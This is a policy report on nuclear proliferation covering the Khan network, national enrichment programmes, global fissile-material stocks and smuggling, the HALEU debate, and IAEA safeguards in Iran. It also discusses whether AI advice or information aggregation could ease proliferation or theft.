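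The stolen design also required more than Pakistani industry could supply, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers. His later customers got the same difficult machine and also had to rely on foreign suppliers. They received used and broken parts along with the faulty plans, and Khan said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Because all the customers used the same parts, intelligence services that penetrated the network learned about several programmes at once.

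The comparison of six years with two covers only the development of a machine, not the whole route to a bomb. It also compares Pakistan with a group that probably includes much richer countries, since Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, so Pakistan might well have taken longer than average to develop the simple machine. But even at twice the average, or four years, it would have finished two years sooner than it did.

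Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of centrifuges, on balance, a success for non-proliferation. That conclusion holds only if Khan's customers could have developed a basic centrifuge without him, as Kemp believes nearly all states could. If Iran could have done so, his network slowed its programme and made it harder to hide. If it could not, the network gave it an enrichment programme it would otherwise have lacked, though a slow and poorly hidden one.

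Libya made little use of anything it bought. Pakistan's case is more worrying, because its programme was slow and wasteful but still produced a nuclear arsenal.

### Five programmes compared

The countries that most worried Western governments after 1970 differed in more than their access to plans:

| Country | Management | Industrial base | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | rival uranium and plutonium programmes; little control over Khan | too weak for the design it chose | stolen plans, foreign parts | bomb |
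| Iraq | feuding agencies; bad news withheld from the leader | weak, with too few trained staff | equipment from Germany and elsewhere in the late 1980s | stopped by war |
| Libya | state institutions largely dismantled | almost none | Khan's network, a Soviet reactor, foreign staff | abandoned in 2003 |
| Iran | poor at first; a stronger state than Iraq or Libya | limited at first, advanced by 2016 | Khan's plans and parts | large enrichment programme, no known bomb |
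| North Korea | authoritarian, but made better technical choices | able to make its own parts | designs from Khan's network | bomb, first with plutonium |

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan programmes from archives and interviews with scientists and officials. She found that both dictators had weakened state institutions to protect their own power, which left them without the means to plan, run and check a complicated technical project (*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, 2016).

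Libya had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who did not come to work. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during Libya's 1977 conflict with Egypt and apparently won better conditions. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and nobody could repair what broke. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor. Libyan scientists tried to make centrifuges throughout the 1980s but produced none. The authorities nevertheless believed at one point that they were five years from a bomb, as Braut-Hegghammer told a seminar reported by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna.

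Libya's motive also seems to have been weak. Montgomery notes that the programme may have been meant partly as a bargaining chip, and Braut-Hegghammer told the seminar that neither Gaddafi nor Saddam Hussein had made the bomb his first priority. A half-hearted leader and a barely functioning state would produce much the same record, so we can't tell from the Libyan case which mattered more.

Iraq is more revealing, though specialists disagree about it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam wanted the bomb more, but the work advanced little. In 1985 his leading scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and for a while nobody dared to tell Saddam. They finally made the serious mistake of blaming the delay on another agency, run by Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, and Saddam gave Kamil the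 nuclear programme.

Hymans thinks political control became suffocating when Kamil arrived. But Braut-Hegghammer argues that the programme began to make some progress after its reorganisation in the same period. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

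The timing supports her account. Gaurav Kampani, another of Hymans's reviewers, noted that Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. Kampani blamed the chief scientist's authoritarian habits, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He also asked why the same regime could produce missiles and chemical weapons if its politics were the main problem. Those projects may have demanded less of the state, but that again makes the difficulty of the task part of the explanation.

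A few years of pressure and foreign purchases may have done more for Iraq than six years of relative freedom. This does not refute Hymans's general point, since scientists can also run a project badly, but it does count against any simple rule that outside help hurts weak states. The forecast of a bomb by the mid-1990s is still a guess about what would have happened without the Gulf War. Kamil was wrong when he told Saddam in the autumn of 1990 that Iraq was on the threshold.

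North Korea made the best use of what Khan's network offered. It chose a better centrifuge than Iran and Libya had and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward, though it probably enlarged the arsenal that followed.

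In 2016 Braut-Hegghammer judged Iran much more likely to get the bomb than Saudi Arabia, given Iran's stronger state and advanced nuclear infrastructure. By then Iran had spent three decades learning from a bad start. Montgomery's account explains why the early years went slowly, but a state can still master a technology after twenty years of stalled work if it keeps funding the work and nobody stops it.

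### States that could and did not

A country has nuclear latency when it has the technical ability to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. Kemp told MIT News that most countries able to build weapons have not done so, apparently content to know that they could if they had to. Many of the countries that independently developed centrifuges never went further.

Kemp's study includes Sweden among the independent developers of the centrifuge, although Swedish weapons planners had earlier dismissed enrichment as too demanding and too expensive. Either the planners had overestimated the difficulty or the task had become easier, and both explanations support Kemp's argument.

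Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and Brazil and Argentina as countries that pursued them in a limited way. He attributes this largely to a lack of clear motive, though he admits that motive is hard to study. Argentina is an example of this difficulty, since Hymans examined its nuclear programme in detail and concluded that the country never had a weapons project.

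Kemp thinks most governments weigh a bomb they do not urgently need against the trade and security ties they would lose by building one. He also thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, helped to make restraint part of being a respectable country. The US Defense Department used similar reasoning in 1963, when it predicted eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), the department expected cost, law, moral pressure and lack of military need to deter some governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so its forecast was much closer than President Kennedy's warning of the same year, because the department considered which states would want a bomb as well as which could make one.

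The latent states are good evidence that ability does not lead automatically to weapons. But most of them stopped before they had to make HEU in quantity, so they provide little evidence about how high the barrier is. Nobody knows, for example, how quickly Japan or Italy would have managed it.

If management matters as much as Hymans believes, the next fast programme would come from a well-run country. Michael Chase of the US Naval War College drew this conclusion in his review and named South Korea and Japan, both allies that now rely on American protection. This idea is now known as "friendly" proliferation, a term Dalton (2026) uses in the title of an article in The Washington Quarterly.

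### Does outside knowledge help?

Kemp and Montgomery agree that organisation matters, and both treat Libya as a country that could not have used good technology even if it had it. They disagree about how much outside knowledge helps. Kemp expects better access to information and better tools to make enrichment easier for almost everyone over time, whereas Montgomery expects that knowledge developed in one country will often be poorly suited to another, and that using it will alert other governments.

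Statistical studies have not settled whether peaceful nuclear assistance helps spread nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann's analysis of more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. But governments that already want a bomb have a reason to seek peaceful help, so this ambition may partly explain the agreements. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies of this kind overlook how suppliers have used assistance to strengthen non-proliferation.

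Hymans takes a middle position. He thinks foreign help greatly benefits well-managed projects, but benefits badly managed ones far less and may seriously harm them. His main example of harm is Yugoslavia, where Western programmes for peaceful nuclear cooperation gave talented scientists a way to leave. When President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, after India's test, too few of them remained. Fuhrmann struggled to think of another country where this had happened. Montgomery's statistical study, "Stop Helping Me", supports Hymans, as it found that assistance can impede nuclear programmes.

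Montgomery acknowledges a further difficulty with all these comparisons. Countries that seek help are often the ones least able to use it, so their slow progress may come from the weakness that made them ask rather than from the help.

The five programmes fit Hymans's version best. North Korea used foreign designs to develop its own production, and Iraq seems to have advanced when foreign equipment arrived after a reorganisation. Libya received as much outside help as anyone but built nothing. Outside knowledge did not replace a working organisation in any of these countries, but it helped where one existed, even if that organisation was harsh and inefficient.

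### An adviser instead of a blueprint

Khan's customers received fixed plans. Gernot Zippe, by contrast, had to rebuild the Soviet centrifuge in Virginia from memory, because the Soviets had not let him take any notes or reports, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. Unlike a set of plans, a person who knows why a design works can answer questions about it, notice a mistake and adjust to the tools at hand. Zippe also had the support of a capable American university and a government sponsor, so the form of the knowledge does not fully explain his success.

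An AI model with enough expertise would resemble Zippe more than Khan's drawings, because it could adapt its advice to the user's circumstances. According to Montgomery, the drawings failed partly because they had gaps, lacked explanations and depended on an industry that the buyer didn't have. A good adviser could help with all three problems. It might help even more by steering a user away from an unsuitable project, since Pakistan's choice of an overambitious design seems to have delayed it by years. This adaptability is the best reason to doubt that the history of stolen blueprints will be a reliable guide to AI.

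However, the adviser would have to be right, and clients would have to follow the advice. Some of Khan's plans were wrong, and a confident but wrong answer would mislead engineers in the same way. The governments that bought from Khan wanted a short cut, and being told to build up domestic industry patiently would have disappointed them.

Other failures had little to do with the quality of advice. Libya lacked a steady electricity supply and staff who came to work. In Iraq, Saddam knew no nuclear science and depended on scientists who told him only part of the truth. An AI adviser could have helped him question their reports, but if it had relied on them too, it would have been misled about many of the same things. The scientists would have had the same reasons to hide bad news from it.

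In Montgomery's terms, adaptive advice would help most with adoption, where missing explanations and a poor fit with local industry cause much of the trouble. It would help less with integration, which depends on leaders and institutions, and it would not stop other governments from reacting. The states with most to gain would be those between Libya, which could not have used the help, and Sweden, which did not need it. They would have engineers, some industry and a functioning organisation, but little experience of enrichment. Pakistan in the 1970s roughly fits that description.

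## Can the hard step be avoided with material that already exists?

Libya, Pakistan and the other states compared above all set out to make their own fissile material. A terrorist group is very unlikely to manage this, because an enrichment plant needs a fixed site, a large skilled staff and years of undisturbed work. The group would have to steal or buy material that a government had already made. That would let it skip enrichment, the step at which Libya failed, so analysts of nuclear terrorism worry more about existing stocks than about a group enriching its own uranium.

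Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, make the usual argument that access to material is the main bottleneck. A non-state group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon, but it might manage a crude device using public information. Material alone would not be enough, however, as Pakistan's engineers found after China reportedly gave them enough HEU for two bombs.

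Israel, like Pakistan, may have started with another country's uranium. SIPRI notes that Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965. Neither account is certain, and both countries also made their own material. But the reported amounts are far larger than any that police are known to have seized from smugglers since the early 1990s.

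### How much there is, and who holds it

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) keeps the standard public inventory. At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Both figures leave out material that is still in irradiated reactor fuel, which is too radioactive to handle easily. SIPRI publishes the breakdown by country, except that the last plutonium figure below follows from IPFM's total for states without nuclear weapons:

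| Owner | HEU (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 476 | 88 |
| France | 29 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 120 |
| China | 14 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 0.6 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Japan | counted below | 44 |
| All others | over 4, plus an uncertain amount in North Korea | about 2.6 |

Russia and the United States own 93% of the world's HEU, and nearly nine-tenths of the global stock is in weapons or available for them. By contrast, about three-quarters of the world's plutonium is outside weapons stocks, and most of that came from civilian reprocessing in Britain, France, Russia and Japan. Some of it is stored outside the country that owns it. Japan has only 8.6 of its 44 tonnes in the country, and Britain was storing 24 tonnes of foreign plutonium on top of its own at the end of 2024, according to IPFM's *2024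 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

These totals are a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a few kilograms in a badly guarded building may be easier to steal than a hundred tonnes in a military store. Countries without nuclear weapons hold only about a third of one per cent of the world's HEU, but that is still 158 significant quantities, the IAEA's accounting unit.

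Only about 8 tonnes of HEU, less than 1% of the total, are under international safeguards. By comparison, 165 tonnes of plutonium are under safeguards or some other monitoring, though that includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but, in IPFM's judgement, is unlikely to be inspecting at present. For nearly all HEU, the outside world relies on the owner's guards and records.

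Outsiders' estimates are too imprecise to reveal a theft. SIPRI's estimate of Russia's military HEU has a margin of error of plus or minus 120 tonnes, more than 4,000 significant quantities. Russia presumably knows its own holdings more precisely, but how much more precisely is not public.

The stocks are no longer shrinking much. In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised to remove some of their weapons material from military use permanently, and they eliminated part of it. The largest effort, which finished in 2013, diluted 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations. But the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry, and Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, and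 Israel is believed to be.

### What smugglers have been caught with

The IAEA has kept a database of lost, stolen and smuggled material since the mid-1990s, with cases going back to 1993. By the end of 2025 it held 4,626 incidents. Only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Much of the rest involved contaminated scrap or radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which can injure people but cannot cause a nuclear explosion. The IAEA linked 359 incidents, about 8%, to likely trafficking or malicious use, including frauds in which the seller had nothing radioactive.

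HEU and plutonium make up a very small part of this. In its fact sheet for 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) listed 12 trafficking incidents involving HEU and 2 involving plutonium. In another 18 cases, HEU turned up where it should not have been, with no sign of trafficking. The agency was particularly concerned that HEU kept appearing in scrap metal.

Most of the seizures of weapons-usable material involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the latest in 1994. Four seizures listed in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, from September 2000 to July 2001, ranged from less than a milligram of plutonium to about five grams of HEU. Police investigations uncovered three of them. The same list includes a case involving 0.9 kilograms of HEU enriched to 30%.

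The sellers were mostly amateurs looking for money. The IAEA describes ad hoc planning and little technical skill, though a few cases in the past decade looked better organised and involved people with a record of trafficking. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024, three of them likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use.

These records cover only detected cases. States report to the database voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participants reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The most worrying detail in the older fact sheet is that some of the seized grams appeared to be samples from larger unsecured stocks. The fact sheet does not record whether anyone found those stocks. Still, more than thirty years have passed without a known seizure of kilogram quantities, and no group has shown that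 it has such material. A large hidden trade would probably have left more traces.

### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had more of what a nuclear programme needs than almost any other terrorist group. Estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Its members included trained chemists, physicists and engineers, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear war was coming.

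The sect also recruited thousands of followers in Russia in the early 1990s, when the Soviet collapse had left guards unpaid and records in disorder. Investigators later found notebooks in which a senior member, who often travelled there, had asked what a nuclear warhead would cost. There is no evidence that anyone sold him a warhead or fissile material. In 1993 the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia and took an interest in the uranium there. The ore would have brought it no closer to a bomb without an enrichment plant, which it had no realistic prospect of building.

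Asahara's followers turned to chemical and biological weapons. The nerve gas they made was poor, but the subway attack still killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. They could buy the ingredients through ordinary-looking companies, but there was no such market for HEU.

This case supports only a limited conclusion. The sect's interest in nuclear weapons lasted only a few years, Asahara was impatient and erratic, and the police broke up the organisation before it could make a longer attempt. Its biological programme also failed, though it needed no fissile material, so poor management was clearly part of the trouble. Still, the case shows that money, scientists and contacts in a country full of poorly guarded material were not enough to get any of it. A group with the same advantages today would also face better-guarded stores.

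### Guarding it and getting rid of it

Security for nuclear material follows two general principles. "Defence in depth" means several independent layers of security, so that no single failure lets a thief through. A "graded approach" means the strictest protection for the most dangerous material. Sites that hold weapons-usable material have armed guards, fortified barriers and, increasingly, computer security specialists. These measures are meant to deter attempts, or else to detect them early and slow them down until help arrives.

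People often confuse this kind of security with safeguards, which are meant to catch a government that diverts its own material. Security is meant to stop anyone else from taking it. A site can do well on one and badly on the other.

Guarding the material costs money for as long as it exists, so the surest protection is to have less of it in fewer places. From the 1950s the United States, and later the Soviet Union, supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, many of them fuelled with HEU. In the late 1970s the United States began converting these reactors to fuel enriched to below 20% and taking back the old fuel. In 1994 a separate operation flew about 600 kilograms of HEU out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan.

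More than thirty countries have given up all their HEU, and *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, links to an announcement of the 111th reactor conversion. Nobody can steal HEU from a country that has none, whereas physical security can't rule out theft.

The remaining HEU is proving hard to eliminate. More than 20 states promised in 2017 to reduce their civilian HEU and report regularly on progress. By SIPRI's count, only two have reported, Norway with less than 4 kilograms and Australia with 2.7 kilograms. Germany, which declares its stock under a different arrangement, still had 0.42 tonnes in research reactors at the end of 2024. Among the largest users, Russia still makes HEU for reactors, and the United States keeps about 85 tonnes in reserve for its naval reactors.

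### What the AI companies' workshops concluded

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a body through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety, examined whether advanced AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. It held a series of workshops for AI developers and nuclear security specialists with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published on 30 January, concluded that the main thing holding back a malicious actor is the difficulty of getting "high-quality nuclear material", not a lack of dangerous nuclear knowledge.

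This confirmation is less independent than it seems. The workshops left out weapons development, because judging it would have needed classified information, and concentrated on the security of sites. The importance of material was therefore closer to an assumption than a result. The organisers did not test whether a group with expert help and material could build a device. The Forum also paid for the workshops, and its members have an interest in the conclusion that the most useful precautions lie outside their own products. The conclusion may still be right. Nuclear specialists held the same view long before AI companies considered the question, and the smuggling record and Aum's failure are both consistent with it.

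If the conclusion is right, it changes where effort should go. In biology or chemistry, an AI company can try to identify inherently dangerous knowledge and stop its models from providing it. The workshop experts found this hard to do for nuclear theft, which depends on the condition of particular buildings and the people who guard them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at the sites may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

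AI still matters to those sites because it could gather and combine scattered information about them, which was the experts' main worry. The civil nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its plants for licensing and public consultation, and in the past the sheer volume gave some protection. Lackner and Kara report that some of the experts were unsure how much the newest models add, since other software can also sift large amounts of data. Both the Forum and VCDNP want the nuclear and AI industries to work together on this, but the Forum admits that it is unclear which of them should act. The sites can publish less, and AI companies can restrict what their models will process. Only the sites can improve their locks, which also help against thieves who don't use AI.

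The argument applies much more to groups than to states. A government that wants an arsenal needs a steady supply of material and will normally have to make it, so the expertise to run a plant remains important.

### Is reactor fuel too close to bomb material?

Decades of removing HEU from civilian sites have rested on the idea that uranium enriched below 20% is safe to leave there. Five physicists and engineers challenged that idea in *Science* in June 2024. They included R. Scott Kemp, whose work on centrifuges appears above, and Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that HALEU in the upper part of its enrichment range can be used in weapons, and that governments were about to spread it around the world without having checked whether it could.

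Part of their case is historical. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, drawing on studies at Los Alamos, judged that uranium enriched below 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium between 10% and 20% could if there was enough of it. The commission therefore allowed only small exports of uranium enriched up to 20%. A new study in the mid-1960s led to American security rules that exempted uranium below 20% regardless of quantity, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same policy in 1979. The reasons for dropping the quantity limit are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues offer two likely ones. Only research reactors used HALEU, in small amounts, and the nuclear industry expected to run on plutonium, which made HALEU look harmless by comparison.

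Neither reason holds now. Many new reactor designs would use hundreds of kilograms to several tonnes of HALEU enriched to just under 20%, and the American government has put billions of dollars into the reactors and their fuel. The paper adds that computer tools useful for weapons design have spread widely, which makes it more important to control materials that once seemed marginal. This matches the Forum's reasoning that control of the material matters more as knowledge becomes easier to get.

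They asked Congress to order a new review by weapons-laboratory experts, checked by independent scientists. Meanwhile, they favoured limiting power-reactor fuel to 10–12% enrichment, which they thought many designs could accept at modest cost. If reactors kept using richer fuel, they wanted large amounts of it guarded as strictly as HEU. Current rules for HALEU are designed to detect a theft early, while those for HEU are designed to prevent it.

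The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It said that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be very complex, and impossible for some types of fuel. It objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own, and complained that the authors had named the new limit before the review they were asking for had taken place. It also called their warning that some countries could be "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory and unsupported.

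The society is right, or nearly right, on that last point. A state could be that close only if it had already done everything else, and the experience of Pakistan, Britain and Livermore suggests that the rest takes years. But the 60-year record is weak reassurance, because it comes from small quantities, which the critics accept were never the problem. The society does not explain in its letter why the same record should hold for reactors that need tonnes.

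Of the critics' two remedies, only the lower limit deals with both theft and a government that decides to use its own fuel for weapons. Better guards would help against thieves, but they would not stop the government they work for.

In January 2025 the head of NNSA (2025) replied that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, with largely classified results, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. She agreed that the type of reactor and the amount and form of its fuel all affect the risk. That concedes part of the critics' argument, since the 20% threshold applies regardless of quantity. Lyman (2025), in *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk*, later argued that a newly declassified document from nearly fifty years ago strengthens the case against HALEU above 10%. He had also co-written the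 Science paper, so this is new evidence cited by an existing critic.

In 2026 the United States still treats 20% enrichment as the line and is promoting HALEU. NNSA makes HALEU for industry by diluting surplus HEU. In March it also shipped 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility to Y-12 at Oak Ridge, for use in new reactor fuel. NNSA presents HALEU as a gain for non-proliferation because it replaces HEU. That is true of research reactors that used to run on HEU, but not of power reactors that would otherwise run on 5% fuel. NNSA has also helped ten American companies build security and safeguards into their designs, and plans to advise them on producing less weapons-usable material.

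Supply may limit the spread of HALEU before policy does. GAO, the congressional auditor, notes that federal law directs the Department of Energy to support domestic production. But GAO found no documented analysis of whether the department's efforts will get companies to expand, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO report analyzes nuclear fuel efforts in national security and commercial sectors*. Urenco's plant in New Mexico received a licence in September 2025 to enrich up to 10%, within the limit the critics proposed. Designers who can use that fuel would avoid the dispute, but most have so far preferred enrichment just below 20%.

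## How do inspections and export controls reinforce the barrier?

A country that imports reactor fuel usually has to promise not to use it for weapons, and inspectors check that it keeps the promise. This political part of the barrier depends on the risk of discovery. It relies on a treaty, IAEA inspections, suppliers' export rules and national intelligence services.

### A promise and an audit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal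 in 2003.

The treaty does not forbid enrichment or limit how far a member may take it, so a government can own most of what it needs for a weapon without breaching the treaty. It can also withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. In the autumn of 2026 Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called again for a debate "without taboos" on acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment's newsletter. Japan has an enrichment plant and several tonnes of separated plutonium, all under inspection. Inspectors could not stop a government that had left the treaty, but other governments would know quite precisely what it had started with.

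Each member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and the places that handle it, and the agency compares those declarations with what its inspectors find. The inspectors measure and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that plants match their declared designs. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

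Inspectors can notice material missing from a declared facility but may never hear of a facility that the state has left out, just as a financial auditor may never hear of an account that a client has left out. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, is meant to deal with this weakness. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and let inspectors visit places beyond its declared facilities. The IAEA repeats in its June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that without the protocol it cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" there.

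Some governments still do without it. The nuclear agreement the United States has proposed with Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Such short notice makes it hard to clean up a declared plant before inspectors arrive, but it doesn't help them find an undeclared one.

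### Suppliers and spies

The treaty also bars its members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material will be under IAEA safeguards. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on stricter conditions. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group lists goods that members should sell only under certain conditions, and asks for particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and each member enforces them through its own laws.

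If Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, export controls cannot stop a determined country. They can still leave it with worse equipment and longer delays. They also give the authorities evidence of what the country is trying to buy, since a refused order is a record of who wanted the goods.

The IAEA relies on declarations, its own measurements, published information, commercial satellite images and whatever governments choose to pass on. It has no spies and cannot force its way into a building. Intelligence services can recruit informers and intercept messages, but they have no right to enter a plant and take a sample. Their assessments can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government wrongly asserted that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, while IAEA inspectors working in the country reported that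 they had found no evidence of this.

### Why the system concentrates on material

Every known weapons programme has had to obtain HEU or plutonium, so monitoring those materials covers all the routes to a weapon. An inspector who knows how much material went into a plant can check whether the right amount came out, but can't measure what a physicist has understood. Production is also far easier to observe than weapon design, which took only three people at Livermore.

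The IAEA's legal authority comes from agreements about nuclear material, so its routine inspections largely don't cover weapons research that doesn't involve such material.

This focus means that most of the warning comes while a state is making its material. Once the state has a stock of HEU, the remaining work is much harder for outsiders to see. The agency tries to compensate by checking HEU often. Its guidelines say it should verify material like Iran's every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

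### Reform after failure

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and reported nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. Iraq had counted mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had dropped in the 1940s as inefficient. A defector helped guide the inspectors. Intelligence services had done little better than the IAEA, since the wartime coalition did not know about several of the programme's main sites when it chose its targets.

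Iraq's case led to most of the modern system. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, decided that states should report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. The old rule normally required a report only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the same year the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to control dual-use goods, ordinary industrial equipment that a nuclear programme can also use, because Iraq had bought a great deal of it. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

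These reforms applied only to states that accepted them. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. Iran was still following the old reporting rule, so it could argue that it did not yet have to declare the site. Over the following year, inspectors established that Iran had also imported uranium and used it in centrifuge tests without telling the IAEA, which the old rule did not excuse. Iran then accepted the newer reporting rule and applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 until February 2006. It applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped implementing both the protocol and the newer reporting rule in February 2021. The IAEA's first investigation of Iran's secret work ran until 2015, and a second began in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive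 Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

A. Q. Khan's network exposed another gap in export controls, which had developed around a few industrial countries and their companies. Khan's suppliers were private businessmen who had parts made wherever the law was weak. By 2003 American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. That October the authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya gave up its programme in December. The Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against proliferation by non-state actors, as Pan and Cheng (2025) note in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. This made export control a duty for countries that had never thought of themselves as nuclear suppliers, though many have been slow to carry it out.

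Routine inspection of declared sites exposed none of these three programmes. They came to light through a lost war, a group of exiles and an intelligence operation. That is a poor record for the IAEA's traditional work, but the sample is biased, because a government that decided against diverting material because inspectors were counting it would leave no case to study. Safeguards had also pushed Iraq and Iran into building secret facilities, which cost more than misusing declared ones and gave informers something to reveal.

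### What inspectors knew about Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran. The United States joined on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. The IAEA has an unusually exact estimate of how much enriched uranium Iran held on the first day of the campaign. The table shows the part held as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges use. Iran had another 834 kilograms in other forms.

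| Enrichment | Amount (kg of uranium) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 26% |
| up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 67% |
| up to 20% | 184.1 | 2% |
| up to 60% | 440.9 | 5% |
| Total | 9,040.5 | 100% |

The material in the second-to-last row caused the alarm. Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have made and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%, and its 440.9 kilograms contain about ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from the plants' operating records. Safeguards worked as designed for this material, but they did not stop Iran from making it, and the safeguards agreement gave the agency no power to do so.

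The agency knew far less about Iran's centrifuges. Since February 2021 it had been without access to the workshops that made and assembled them, so by June 2025 it could not tell how many Iran had in storage. It also had a long-running dispute with Iran about traces of uranium at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over those traces.

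On the same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the attack began that morning and they have still not been there.

### How the access went

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was supposed to restart inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement and ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution against Iran. In early February 2026 the agency noticed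 regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

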